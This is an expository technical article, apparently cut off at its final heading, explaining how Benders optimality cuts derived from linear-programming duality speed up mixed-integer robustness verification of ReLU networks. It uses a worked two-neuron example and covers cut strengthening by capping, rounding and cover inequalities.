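# Benders Optimality Cuts in Mixed-Integer Neural Network Verification

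## Neural network verification as a mixed-integer program

Neural network verification mathematically proves how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. The most studied property is robustness. An image classifier is robust at a given picture if no change to the pixels within a stated limit alters its answer. A picture changed within that limit that does alter the answer is called an adversarial example. Testing can find adversarial examples, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, pointed out that later attacks often defeated defences that had looked successful on publication. For one classifier of handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their verifier found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the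 test images and proved the classifier robust at all the others.

The verifier turns the question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be integers, here 0 or 1. Solvers split such a program into cases, and the number of cases can be very large. Benders optimality cuts are linear inequalities that a solver derives from one case and that hold in all the others. They come from Benders decomposition, which Jacques Benders published in 1962.

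### The smallest margin

The networks considered here are ReLU networks. Each neuron j in a hidden layer computes a pre-activation a_j, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. It then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, to produce the output h_j = max(0, a_j). The last layer computes one score per class as a weighted sum, without a ReLU, and the network chooses the class with the highest score.

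The margin m is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score. Each coordinate of the input may move a fixed distance up or down from its original value, so the allowed inputs form a box. If the smallest margin over the box is positive, the correct class outscores that rival on every allowed input. The network is robust if this holds for every rival, so a classifier of ten digits requires nine minimisations. Franco, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) write these as a single problem with an outer minimum over the rival classes in *Quantum Robustness Verification*. For the digit classifier above, Tjeng and colleagues could eliminate an average of 6.57 classes per image using only rough bounds on the scores.

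Verification depends only on the sign of the minimum margin, so the solver can stop once it has determined that sign, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) note in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. A positive lower bound on the margin is enough to prove robustness, even if the exact minimum is unknown. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, use the same fact with the signs reversed because they maximise the rival's lead.

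### One binary variable per uncertain neuron

Everything in this minimisation is linear except the ReLUs. Suppose that the verifier has already proved limits l_j ≤ a_j ≤ u_j for a neuron, with l_j negative and u_j positive. These limits are the neuron bounds. Because they have opposite signs the neuron is unstable: it may be active (passing a_j through) or inactive (giving zero), depending on the input. Tjeng and colleagues encode it with a binary variable y_j, where 1 stands for active, and four linear constraints:

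- h_j ≥ 0
- h_j ≥ a_j
- h_j ≤ u_j·y_j
- h_j ≤ a_j + |l_j|·(1 − y_j)

Each value of the binary variable y_j recovers exactly one branch of the ReLU. If y_j = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h_j ≤ a_j, which together with the second gives h_j = a_j. The first constraint then requires a_j ≥ 0, and the third repeats the known upper bound. If y_j = 0, the third constraint becomes h_j ≤ 0, which together with the first gives h_j = 0. The second constraint then requires a_j ≤ 0, and the fourth repeats the known lower bound.

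*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves the converse, that every true pair of a_j and h_j satisfies the four constraints for some choice of y_j. When a_j is zero, both choices work.

This is called the big-M formulation because textbooks use a large constant M in place of u_j and |l_j|. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used encoding of ReLU networks. Some versions, including the one in Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, replace both bounds with a single M, the larger of |l_j| and u_j. This is valid but can slow the solver. When Tjeng and colleagues made only this change to their verifier, the mean solve time per image rose from 0.08 seconds to 133 seconds.

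### Stable neurons and where the bounds come from

If l_j ≥ 0, the neuron is active on the whole box and h_j = a_j. If u_j ≤ 0, it is inactive and h_j = 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable and needs no binary variable. Most neurons in a network trained for robustness can be stable. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained by different methods. One had 121 unstable neurons per image on average and took 3.5 seconds to verify; the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. The verifier could also discard more rival classes for the first network, so the unstable neurons may not account for the whole difference in time.

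Verifiers compute neuron bounds with several methods, which trade speed against tightness. Interval arithmetic propagates each input's lowest and highest values through the weighted sums, neuron by neuron, ignoring that neurons share inputs. Linear bound propagation encloses each ReLU between straight lines and substitutes these backwards through the layers, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. The slowest of the usual methods solves optimisation problems for each neuron, minimising and then maximising a_j over an approximation of the earlier layers. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve these optimisation problems only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined.

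Xu and colleagues show that even an unstable neuron in the last hidden layer needs a binary variable only if its output lowers the margin, because when the output raises the margin, the minimisation pushes h_j down to max(0, a_j). They estimate that this removes about half of that layer's binaries, and prove that no such reduction is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP.

### A network with two neurons

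A very small network is enough to show the whole machinery. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

The margin is m = 2.5 − h1 − h2. Interval arithmetic bounds both pre-activations between −2 and 2. These bounds are exact because each pre-activation reaches both values at corners of the box. Both neurons are unstable and lower the margin, so each needs a binary variable.

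An activation pattern sets each unstable neuron to active or inactive, which fixes all the binaries. There are four patterns here. Within each one, the network is a linear function, and the smallest margin is easy to find.

| Pattern (y1, y2) | Inputs that produce it | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5, wherever x1 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5, at (1, 1) |
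| (0, 1) | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5, at (1, −1) |
| (0, 0) | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, everywhere |

The true minimum is therefore 0.5, and the network is robust. Checking every pattern is infeasible for networks of realistic size, because k unstable neurons give 2^k patterns. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, as Xu and colleagues recount, so any method will probably take exponential time in the worst case.

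### The linear relaxation

The linear relaxation lets each y_j take any value from 0 to 1. This turns the mixed-integer program into a linear program, which has only continuous variables and is far easier to solve. The relaxation keeps every original solution and adds new ones, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. The network is therefore robust if the relaxed minimum is positive, but a negative relaxed minimum doesn't settle whether it is robust.

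What the relaxation allows for a single neuron has a simple shape. The third constraint gives y_j ≥ h_j/u_j. Putting that into the fourth and rearranging leaves

h_j ≤ u_j·(a_j + |l_j|) / (u_j + |l_j|),

which is the straight line from the point where a_j = l_j and h_j = 0 to the point where both equal u_j. Gokavarapu proves that this line, with h_j ≥ 0 and h_j ≥ a_j, bounds exactly the triangle that the relaxed constraints permit.

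In the small network, the line is h_j ≤ 1 + a_j/2. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1, so the actual ReLUs each output 1 and the margin is 0.5. The relaxation also allows each output to be 1.5, with y1 = y2 = 0.75, which gives a margin of −0.5, the lowest of any relaxed solution. The network is robust, but the relaxation alone cannot prove this because its minimum margin is negative.

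The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU when only the bounds on a_j are known. Tjeng and colleagues observe that tighter relaxations exist when a_j is a sum of several inputs with known ranges, as it is here. Anderson and colleagues used this extra information to build stronger formulations.

### Branch-and-bound

To close the gap, a solver has to restore the binary constraints, which branch-and-bound does a few at a time, starting from the relaxation. If the lower bound is not positive, the solver picks a neuron j and solves two new relaxations, one with y_j = 0 and one with y_j = 1. It drops a branch if the branch's lower bound is positive or its constraints are infeasible, and splits the remaining branches again. If it finds an input whose actual margin is negative, it stops because the network is not robust.

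On the small network the first bound is −0.5. Splitting on the first neuron gives 0.5 for y1 = 0, which finishes that branch. For y1 = 1 the bound stays at −0.5, because the relaxation's optimum is now at the corner (1, 1), where a2 = 0 but h2 can still be as large as 1. Splitting this branch on y2 gives a bound of 0.5 on both sides. This takes five linear programs in total, one more than solving each of the four patterns separately. Branch-and-bound saves work when a positive bound high in the tree rules out many patterns at once. This can happen very early. In the tests by Tjeng and colleagues, the digit classifier with 121 unstable neurons had a median of zero explored nodes per image.

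Mixed-integer solvers have also become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware, according to Vidal and Ferry (2026) in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Even so, the leading verifiers no longer solve a linear program at every node of a large network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors and uses the mixed-integer program for smaller networks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also uses mixed-integer solving among other techniques.

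### Linear programming duality

Every linear program comes with a way to prove lower bounds on its minimum. Write the program as: minimise c·z subject to A·z ≥ b, where z collects all the variables. Choose a non-negative multiplier for each constraint, and call the list of multipliers p. If the weighted sum of the constraints has exactly c on its left-hand side, that is, if p·A = c, then every allowed z satisfies

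c·z = p·A·z ≥ p·b.

So p·b is a lower bound on the minimum. A list p that meets these two conditions is called dual-feasible, and finding the one with the largest p·b is itself a linear program, called the dual. Every dual-feasible p gives a valid bound, a fact known as weak duality. If the original program has a finite minimum, an optimal p gives exactly that value, which is strong duality. Gokavarapu proposes publishing such multipliers as rational numbers, so that anyone can confirm a verifier's bound by exact arithmetic without trusting the solver that found it.

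The relaxation of the small network illustrates both facts. Let λ_j be the multiplier for h_j ≤ u_j·y_j, and μ_j the one for h_j ≤ a_j + |l_j|·(1 − y_j). The crude choice λ1 = λ2 = 1 and μ1 = μ2 = 0 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2·y1 + 2·y2 ≤ 4, so the margin is at least −1.5, which is a valid but weak bound. Setting all four multipliers to ½ cancels the binaries and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + (a1 + a2)/2 = 2 + x1 ≤ 3, so the margin is at least −0.5. No other multipliers can improve on this bound, because the relaxation has a solution with exactly that margin.

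Duality also applies once the solver has fixed every binary. The remaining problem, called the subproblem, is a linear program in the inputs and the neuron values. Its minimum, v(y), is the smallest margin for the pattern y. Franco and colleagues set up the subproblem and its dual this way for a general ReLU network. For the pattern (1, 1), setting μ1 = μ2 = 1 and λ1 = λ2 = 0 gives h1 + h2 ≤ a1 + a2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which equals v(1, 1).

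## Turning a dual solution into a cut on the binaries

The multipliers μ1 = μ2 = 1 prove that the small network's margin is at least 0.5 for the pattern (1, 1). They also bound the margin for the other three patterns, provided that the binaries stay in the calculation as symbols. Adding the constraints h_j ≤ a_j + 2·(1 − y_j) for both neurons gives

h1 + h2 ≤ a1 + a2 + 2·(1 − y1) + 2·(1 − y2).

Since a1 + a2 = 2·x1 is at most 2, the margin satisfies

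m ≥ 0.5 − 2·(1 − y1) − 2·(1 − y2)

for every allowed input and the pattern it produces. At (1, 1) this is the old bound of 0.5. It falls to −1.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and to −3.5 at (0, 0). Those bounds are weak, but they are true, and the solver got them without solving another linear program. An inequality of this kind is an optimality cut.

### The subproblem and its dual

Let ȳ be the pattern that the solver has fixed. Most of the subproblem's constraints don't involve the binaries: the limits of the box, the equations that define each a_j, the equations for stable neurons, and h_j ≥ 0 and h_j ≥ a_j. Only two constraints per unstable neuron do. With the variables of the linear program on the left and everything else on the right, they are:

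- −h_j ≥ −u_j·y_j, with multiplier λ_j
- a_j − h_j ≥ −|l_j|·(1 − y_j), with multiplier μ_j

The whole method depends on the binaries appearing only on the right-hand sides of the constraints. Dual-feasible multipliers p have to satisfy p·A = c, where A contains the left-hand coefficients and c the coefficients of the margin, and neither contains a binary. (An equation counts as two opposite inequalities.) The right-hand sides b enter only the dual's objective, p·b, so changing the pattern changes the objective but not which multipliers are feasible.

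Unlike the dual, the subproblem has a fixed objective, the margin, and a feasible set that changes with the pattern. An input that solves the subproblem for one pattern usually produces no other pattern, so it gives no lower bound for the others, but the dual multipliers do.

In the small network the dual is short enough to write out. Both neurons lower the margin, so the minimisation pushes each h_j up against its upper limits, and the multipliers for h_j ≥ 0 and h_j ≥ a_j can stay at zero. The coefficient of h_j in the margin is −1, and matching it requires λ_j + μ_j = 1. That leaves μ1 and μ2, each free between 0 and 1. The largest value of μ1·a1 + μ2·a2 over the box is 2·max(μ1, μ2), which makes the dual objective

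2.5 − 2·max(μ1, μ2) − 2·Σ [(1 − μ_j)·y_j + μ_j·(1 − y_j)].

For the pattern (1, 1), this simplifies to −1.5 + 2·min(μ1, μ2), which has a maximum of 0.5 at μ1 = μ2 = 1. For (0, 0), it simplifies to 2.5 − 2·max(μ1, μ2) − 2·μ1 − 2·μ2, which has a maximum of 2.5 at μ1 = μ2 = 0. The solver searches the same square of multipliers in both cases, and the two maxima are at opposite corners.

### The general cut and its proof

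Take any dual-feasible multipliers for a general network and leave the pattern y open. In the bound p·b, each λ_j contributes −λ_j·u_j·y_j and each μ_j contributes −μ_j·|l_j|·(1 − y_j). All the other constraints contribute fixed numbers. Let C be the sum of those numbers and any constant in the margin, and let η be a variable that stands for the smallest margin under the pattern y. The optimality cut is

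η ≥ C − Σ λ_j·u_j·y_j − Σ μ_j·|l_j|·(1 − y_j),

where both sums run over the unstable neurons.

The cut is valid for every pattern y by weak duality. If an allowed input produces y, that input and its neuron values satisfy all the constraints for y, so the margin at that input is at least the right-hand side of the cut. This is true of every such input, so v(y) is also at least that large. If no allowed input produces y, v(y) counts as infinite and the cut holds.

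The argument doesn't require optimal multipliers, so a solver that stops early on the dual still obtains a valid cut. If the multipliers are optimal for the pattern ȳ, the right-hand side equals v(ȳ) at ȳ by strong duality. At every other pattern, it is a lower bound on v.

Because of rounding, multipliers from a floating-point solver usually miss the condition p·A = c by a tiny amount, and the proof requires that condition to hold exactly. Since every variable has known limits, a verifier can calculate the most that the mismatch could change the bound and lower C by that amount.

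### Reading the coefficients

If some input produces ȳ, the cut can be simplified, because the dual has an optimal solution in which λ_j = 0 for every neuron that is active in ȳ and μ_j = 0 for every inactive neuron. At ȳ, the constraints with these multipliers only repeat the neuron bounds. The remaining constraints already make each h_j equal to the true ReLU output, layer by layer, and every true output satisfies the neuron bounds. Removing the redundant constraints therefore doesn't change the subproblem's minimum, so their multipliers can be zero.

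With such a solution every subtracted term vanishes at ȳ, so C = v(ȳ). The cut becomes

η ≥ v(ȳ) − Σ μ_j·|l_j|·(1 − y_j) − Σ λ_j·u_j·y_j,

where the first sum covers the neurons active in ȳ and the second those inactive in it. Switching off an active neuron lowers the bound by μ_j·|l_j|. Switching on an inactive one lowers it by λ_j·u_j. Each of these penalties is a multiplier times a neuron bound.

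The multiplier measures how sensitive the margin is to that neuron. Suppose neuron j is active and its constraint h_j ≤ a_j becomes h_j ≤ a_j + δ, so the output may exceed its true value by δ. Weak duality then guarantees that the smallest margin falls by at most μ_j·δ. In the small network at (1, 1), allowing h1 an extra 0.1 lowers the smallest margin from 0.5 to 0.4, which is the largest drop possible when μ1 = 1. If a multiplier is zero, the neuron can switch without changing the bound.

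The neuron bound measures how far the switch loosens the constraint. Setting y1 = 0 loosens h1 ≤ a1 by δ = 2, to h1 ≤ a1 + 2. On its own, this would let the smallest margin fall to −1.5, the value of the cut at (0, 1). But setting y1 = 0 also tightens h1 ≤ 2 to h1 ≤ 0, and the cut adds nothing back for this because λ1 = 0. The true smallest margin at (0, 1) is 0.5, so the cut is too low by the full penalty of 2.

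The cut proves a positive margin for every pattern whose penalties add up to less than v(ȳ). Suppose a network has 20 unstable neurons, v(ȳ) = 2.5 and every penalty is 1. One linear program then settles 211 patterns: ȳ itself, the 20 that differ from it in one neuron and the 190 that differ in two. That is a lot for one linear program, though the network has more than a million patterns. If every penalty is at least v(ȳ), the cut settles only ȳ and proves no more robustness than a no-good cut, which removes one pattern from the search.

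### Two linear programs for four patterns

The cut derived from (1, 1) belongs to the unfavourable case, because its budget is 0.5 and both penalties are 2. The pattern (0, 0) is much better placed. Its smallest margin is 2.5, and the optimal multipliers there are λ1 = λ2 = 1 and μ1 = μ2 = 0. They give h1 + h2 ≤ 2·y1 + 2·y2, and hence the cut

η ≥ 2.5 − 2·y1 − 2·y2.

These multipliers also gave the crude bound of −1.5 on the linear relaxation. That calculation set both binaries to 1 in the last step. The cut keeps them as variables, so its bound is much higher for patterns with few active neurons.

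| Pattern (y1, y2) | Cut from (1, 1) | Cut from (0, 0) | Larger value | v(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | −3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both cuts are valid for every activation pattern, so the larger of their two values is a lower bound for each pattern. This bound is at least 0.5 for all four patterns, so the network is robust. The same result follows without the table. If both neurons are active, the cut from (1, 1) gives 0.5. Otherwise y1 + y2 is at most 1, and the cut from (0, 0) gives at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

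The solver needed two linear programs, compared with four for checking every pattern and five for the branch-and-bound search. It never solved one for (1, 0) or (0, 1). The larger value equals v(y) in every row partly by luck. In a bigger network, two cuts will rarely match v(y) so closely, and the solver needs a systematic way to find the patterns that its cuts have not ruled out.

### The master problem

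The master problem finds them. Its variables are the binaries and η, without any inputs or neuron values:

minimise η over all 0/1 settings of y, subject to every cut found so far.

The master problem's minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum margin. Every cut is valid, so the input with the smallest margin gives a pattern y and a margin η that satisfy all of them, and the master problem's minimum can't be higher than this η. A positive minimum proves robustness. Otherwise, the current cuts allow a margin of zero or less at the minimising y, so that pattern is the natural one to examine next.

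With only the cut from (1, 1), the small network's master problem has its minimum at (0, 0), where η = −3.5. Solving the subproblem at (0, 0) gives the other cut, which raises the minimum to 0.5. Solving the subproblem at (1, 1) had already produced an input with a margin of 0.5, so this lower bound is exact.

With enough cuts, the master problem becomes exact. The dual-feasible multipliers form a polyhedron with finitely many corners, and at least one corner attains the dual optimum whenever it is finite. Every reachable pattern therefore has a corner whose cut equals v(y) at that pattern. One cut per corner is enough for the reachable patterns, and a different kind of inequality excludes the patterns that no input can produce. The number of corners may be exponential, so in practice a solver generates cuts only as it needs them.

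The linear programs solve for the inputs and the neuron values, but the master problem is still a combinatorial search over 0/1 variables and can be hard.

### Benders's partitioning method

This division of labour comes from *Partitioning procedures for solving mixed-variables programming problems* (Benders, 1962). *Jacques Benders and his decomposition algorithm* (Aardal, Hurkens and Lenstra) recounts that Benders had worked since 1955 at the Shell laboratories in Amsterdam, where he encountered refinery planning problems. Linear programming suited these problems well except when they involved discrete choices. The decomposition was the subject of his 1960 doctoral thesis, and the 1962 article has more than 17,000 citations.

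The article's setting is much wider than mixed-integer programming. Benders maximises c·x + f(y) subject to A·x + F(y) ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where y may come from any set and the functions f and F need not be linear. The problem only has to become a linear program in x once y is fixed. The article's partitioning theorem reduces this problem to an equivalent one over y and a single extra number, with constraints built from dual multipliers. As in verification, the set of dual-feasible multipliers doesn't depend on y. If F is linear, as it is for the big-M constraints, the resulting constraints are linear in y.

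Benders also saw that listing all the constraints in advance would be hopeless, so he generated them one step at a time. Aardal and colleagues call the problem with only some of the constraints the incomplete master problem. In a typical test with 29 continuous variables, 27 integer variables and 34 constraints, Benders needed eleven steps. The bounds on the best value were 152.58 and 233.37 after the first step, and both were 179.75 after the last. If all 27 integer variables were binary, as in most of these tests, they had about 134 million possible settings.

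That result is encouraging, but it concerns a small problem with no neural network. Benders reported that the search over the 0/1 variables took reasonable time on the computers of the day only when there were at most about 30 or 40 such variables. Solvers are far faster now, but even the easier of the two digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues compared would need more than a hundred binaries in the master problem for an average image.

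### The matrix form for ReLU networks

Sixty years after Benders's article, Franco and colleagues applied the method to ReLU verification, in what they present as its first use for neural networks. Their motive was to hand the master problem to a quantum computer, but the decomposition itself is the classical one. They write the verification problem as

minimise g·z subject to A·z + B·y ≥ b and C·z ≥ d.

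Here C is a matrix and has nothing to do with the constant in the cut. The remaining symbols correspond as follows.

| Franco and colleagues | Notation used here |
|---|---|
| z | the inputs, the outputs h_j and the class scores |
| g·z | the margin m |
| A·z + B·y ≥ b | h_j ≤ u_j·y_j and h_j ≤ a_j + \|l_j\|·(1 − y_j) |
| C·z ≥ d | the box, h_j ≥ 0 and h_j ≥ a_j |
| q(y) | v(y) |
| α | the multipliers λ_j and μ_j |
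| β | the multipliers of the constraints without binaries |

In this form the cut is α·(b − B·y) + β·d ≤ η, and the matrix B contains the neuron bounds. The constraint h_j ≤ u_j·y_j can be written as −h_j + u_j·y_j ≥ 0, so its entry in B is u_j and its entry in b is 0. With multiplier λ_j, it contributes −λ_j·u_j·y_j to the cut. The other constraint is h_j ≤ a_j + |l_j|·(1 − y_j). Since l_j is negative, |l_j| = −l_j, and the constraint can be written as a_j − h_j + l_j·y_j ≥ l_j. Its entries in B and b are both l_j, so with multiplier μ_j it contributes μ_j·(l_j − l_j·y_j), which equals −μ_j·|l_j|·(1 − y_j).

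The vector z has no entries for the pre-activations because Franco and colleagues replace each a_j with the weighted sum that defines it. This moves the neuron's constant term to the right-hand side. These constant terms and β·d together make up the constant C of the cut. To prove that the master problem decides robustness, Franco and colleagues rewrite the verification problem in Benders's form and then apply the partitioning theorem.

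A more recent version separates the cut into a constant and one coefficient per binary. It appears in work by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*. For the big-M formulation the same rearrangement gives

η ≥ (C − Σ μ_j·|l_j|) + Σ (μ_j·|l_j| − λ_j·u_j)·y_j.

A solver can store these numbers and evaluate the cut at any pattern by adding the coefficients of the active neurons to the constant. Activating a neuron raises the bound if its coefficient is positive and lowers it if the coefficient is negative. The cut from (1, 1), for example, becomes η ≥ −3.5 + 2·y1 + 2·y2.

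Li and colleagues derive their cut for activation functions with any number of linear or constant pieces, where a single neuron may need several binaries. They also allow binaries in both the equations and the inequalities. Neither change affects the proof, because the binaries still appear only on the right-hand sides and the set of dual-feasible multipliers is the same for every pattern.

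## What the cuts add to the linear relaxation

The linear relaxation of the small network gives a bound of −0.5, and the two optimality cuts give 0.5. The solver derived both cuts by adding up constraints already in the relaxation, so the improvement comes from the master problem restricting the binaries to 0 and 1. If the binaries can be fractional, the cuts also give −0.5.

### The subproblem at fractional settings

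The subproblem also defines v(y) for fractional y, between the activation patterns. For example, a solver can fix y1 = y2 = 0.75 and minimise the margin over the inputs and neuron values as before. At such points v(y) is no longer a margin of the real network, because the constraints allow outputs that no ReLU produces.

The function v is convex, which means that between any two settings it never rises above the straight line joining its values there. To see why, let z and z′ be optimal solutions of the subproblems for settings y and y′. The constraints are linear in z and y together, so the midpoint of z and z′ satisfies the constraints for the midpoint of y and y′. Its margin is the average of v(y) and v(y′), so the minimum at the midpoint can't be higher than that. The same argument works for every other point between y and y′.

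Strong duality gives a second proof that v is convex. It implies that v(y) is the largest value that any optimality cut gives at y. Each cut is linear in y, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. In *Disjunctive Benders Decomposition*, Fang, Sin and Byeon (2025) describe the points on or above the graph of v as a polyhedron whose facets each come from a corner of the dual-feasible set.

In the small network, the two cuts from (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the whole function:

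v(y) = max(2.5 − 2·(y1 + y2), −3.5 + 2·(y1 + y2)).

Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), v falls from 2.5 to −0.5 at (0.75, 0.75) and then rises to 0.5. It is positive at all four patterns and negative only where y1 + y2 lies between 1.25 and 1.75.

### Why the relaxation bound doesn't move

Every optimality cut is a non-negative combination of constraints from the full program. Its derivation doesn't require the binaries to be 0 or 1, so the cut holds for every solution of the relaxation, including fractional ones. Adding the cut to the full program, with the margin m in place of η, therefore excludes no solution of the relaxation. The relaxed minimum stays the same, even with more cuts or better multipliers.

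Keeping only the cuts and discarding the rest of the program doesn't tighten the bound either, as long as the binaries may be fractional. At each y, the largest value among all possible cuts is v(y), so minimising over y gives the smallest value of v with each binary between 0 and 1. This equals the relaxation's minimum, because the relaxation minimises over y and the other variables together. Using only some of the cuts may lower the bound but can't raise it.

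On the small network, adding the two cuts

η ≥ 2.5 − 2·(y1 + y2) and η ≥ −3.5 + 2·(y1 + y2)

gives 2η ≥ −1, so η ≥ −0.5. The two cuts cross at y1 + y2 = 1.5, where η is exactly −0.5. The multipliers agree too. The cut from (0, 0) has λ1 = λ2 = 1, the cut from (1, 1) has μ1 = μ2 = 1, and their average sets all four multipliers to ½. Those are the multipliers that proved the relaxation's bound of −0.5.

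Fang and colleagues regard this as an inherent limitation of Benders decomposition. They suspect it is a major reason the method often makes fast progress at first and then becomes very slow. In a small example they give, only two of the 102 integer settings were feasible, and two standard versions of the method each went through more than a quarter of the settings.

### Inequalities in the binaries alone

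Once the binaries have to be 0 or 1, y1 + y2 can't be 1.5, and the master problem's minimum returns to 0.5.

The full program has the same 0/1 restriction, but its constraints make the restriction hard to exploit. In h_j ≤ u_j·y_j, the output h_j can take any value in a range, so a solver can't round anything. An optimality cut doesn't contain the inputs or the neuron values, so its only continuous variable is η. The master problem is also much smaller than the full program. For a digit classifier, the full program has 784 pixel variables and all the neuron values as well as the binaries.

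A verifier can eliminate η as well. It is looking for an input with a margin of zero or less, so only patterns that allow η ≤ 0 are of interest. Let d_j be 1 if neuron j differs from its state in ȳ and 0 if it doesn't. Let w_j be its penalty in the cut, the amount by which that change lowers the bound. Setting η ≤ 0 turns the cut into

Σ w_j·d_j ≥ v(ȳ).

A pattern that violates this inequality has a positive margin, and the verifier can discard it. In the small network, the cut from (0, 0) becomes

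2·(y1 + y2) ≥ 2.5, or y1 + y2 ≥ 1.25.

Since y1 + y2 is a whole number, it must be at least 2, so both neurons are active. The cut from (1, 1) becomes

2·(2 − y1 − y2) ≥ 0.5, or 2 − y1 − y2 ≥ 0.25.

The left-hand side counts the inactive neurons, so at least one is inactive. Since no pattern meets both conditions, no input has a margin of zero or less, and the network is therefore robust.

Without rounding, the two inequalities only restrict y1 + y2 to between 1.25 and 1.75, where v is zero or negative. Rounding them before combining them produces the contradiction.

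The rounded inequalities can strengthen the relaxation of the full program, which the original cuts could not do. Adding either y1 + y2 ≥ 2 or y1 + y2 ≤ 1 raises the relaxed minimum from −0.5 to 0.5, which is enough to prove robustness. The new value shows that the margin is positive, as verification requires, but it is not a bound on the network's smallest margin, because the inequalities apply only to patterns with a margin of zero or less.

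A verifier can use such an inequality only if its relaxation contains the binaries. The usual triangle relaxation doesn't, because it has already replaced each y_j with a bound on h_j. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) therefore starts from the relaxed mixed-integer program, which keeps the binaries, and derives a bound-propagation method that accepts arbitrary linear constraints on them.

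### Capping the penalties

Real penalties are rarely equal, so a solver usually has to do more than divide and round. The simplest step is to cap every penalty at the constant on the right. Take the inequality

5·d1 + 0.6·d2 + 0.6·d3 ≥ 1.

If the first neuron changes, the left-hand side is at least 5, when 1 would be enough. Lowering the coefficient from 5 to 1 allows the same patterns but rules out some fractional settings. Before the change, d1 = 0.2 met the requirement by itself, but afterwards it contributes only 0.2 of the 1 required. In *Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming*, Mexi, Berthold and colleagues (2024) call this step saturation when all the variables are binary and coefficient tightening in the general case.

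In the small network, capping turns 2·d1 + 2·d2 ≥ 0.5 into d1 + d2 ≥ 1, the same result as rounding. It leaves the cut from (0, 0) unchanged, because both penalties are 2, which is less than the constant, 2.5.

When every penalty is at least v(ȳ), capping turns the inequality into Σ d_j ≥ 1, which is the no-good cut for ȳ. Loose neuron bounds tend to make the penalties this large. Capping reduces the coefficients that exceed v(ȳ), but it can't make the cut exclude more patterns.

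### Rounding unequal penalties

A Chvátal-Gomory cut is the general form of the rounding used above. The solver divides the inequality by a positive number, rounds every coefficient up and then rounds the constant up. Rounding the coefficients up can only make the inequality easier to satisfy, since no d_j is negative. The left-hand side is then a whole number for every pattern, so rounding the constant up is safe too. An inequality from Mexi and colleagues shows the effect if its variables stand for changed neurons:

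3·d1 + 3·d2 + 3·d3 + 2·d4 ≥ 7.

Dividing by 3 and rounding gives d1 + d2 + d3 + d4 ≥ 3. Any three changes add up to at least 8 and any two add up to at most 6, so the new inequality allows the same patterns as the original.

Rounding coefficients up can also lose information. Suppose three penalties are 2, 2 and 2.2, and v(ȳ) is 2.5. Dividing by 2 gives

d1 + d2 + 1.1·d3 ≥ 1.25,

and Chvátal-Gomory rounding gives d1 + d2 + 2·d3 ≥ 2. This allows the third neuron to change alone, although its penalty of 2.2 is too small for that. Mixed-integer rounding is more careful. It rounds a coefficient up only part of the way if the coefficient's fractional part is smaller than the constant's. Here the fractional parts are 0.1 and 0.25, so 1.1 becomes 1 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.4. The result, d1 + d2 + 1.4·d3 ≥ 2, again requires at least two changes.

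Both kinds of rounding keep every pattern that the original inequality allowed but remove fractional settings, so the solver has less branching to do.

Capping and rounding have both been used in Benders decomposition outside verification. *Benders decomposition for the large-scale probabilistic set covering problem* (2025) attributes weak Benders cuts to neglecting integrality in the master problem. Earlier work had strengthened the coefficients of feasibility cuts for a similar reason, and the 2025 article proves that mixed-integer rounding gives cuts at least as strong.

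### Counting the neurons that must change

A cover inequality replaces the exact penalties with a count of changed neurons. To find one, the solver sorts the penalties from largest to smallest. If the two largest add up to less than v(ȳ), at least three neurons must change. In the earlier example of 20 neurons with penalties of 1 and v(ȳ) = 2.5, this gives Σ d_j ≥ 3.

The solver can also apply the argument to a group of neurons. If the penalties outside the group add up to less than v(ȳ), at least one neuron in the group must change. When the group is a single neuron, this fixes its binary variable. For example, with penalties of 3, 1, 1 and 1 and v(ȳ) = 3.5, the last three penalties add up to only 3, so the first neuron must change. It contributes 3 of the required 3.5, so at least one of the other three must change as well.

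Counts are short and easy for a solver to process, but they discard the differences between penalties. If one neuron has a penalty of 3, fifty others have 0.1 each, and v(ȳ) is 2.9, the count requires only that some neuron change. The original inequality requires at least 29 of the others to change if the first neuron does not.

### Rounding with the margin still in the cut

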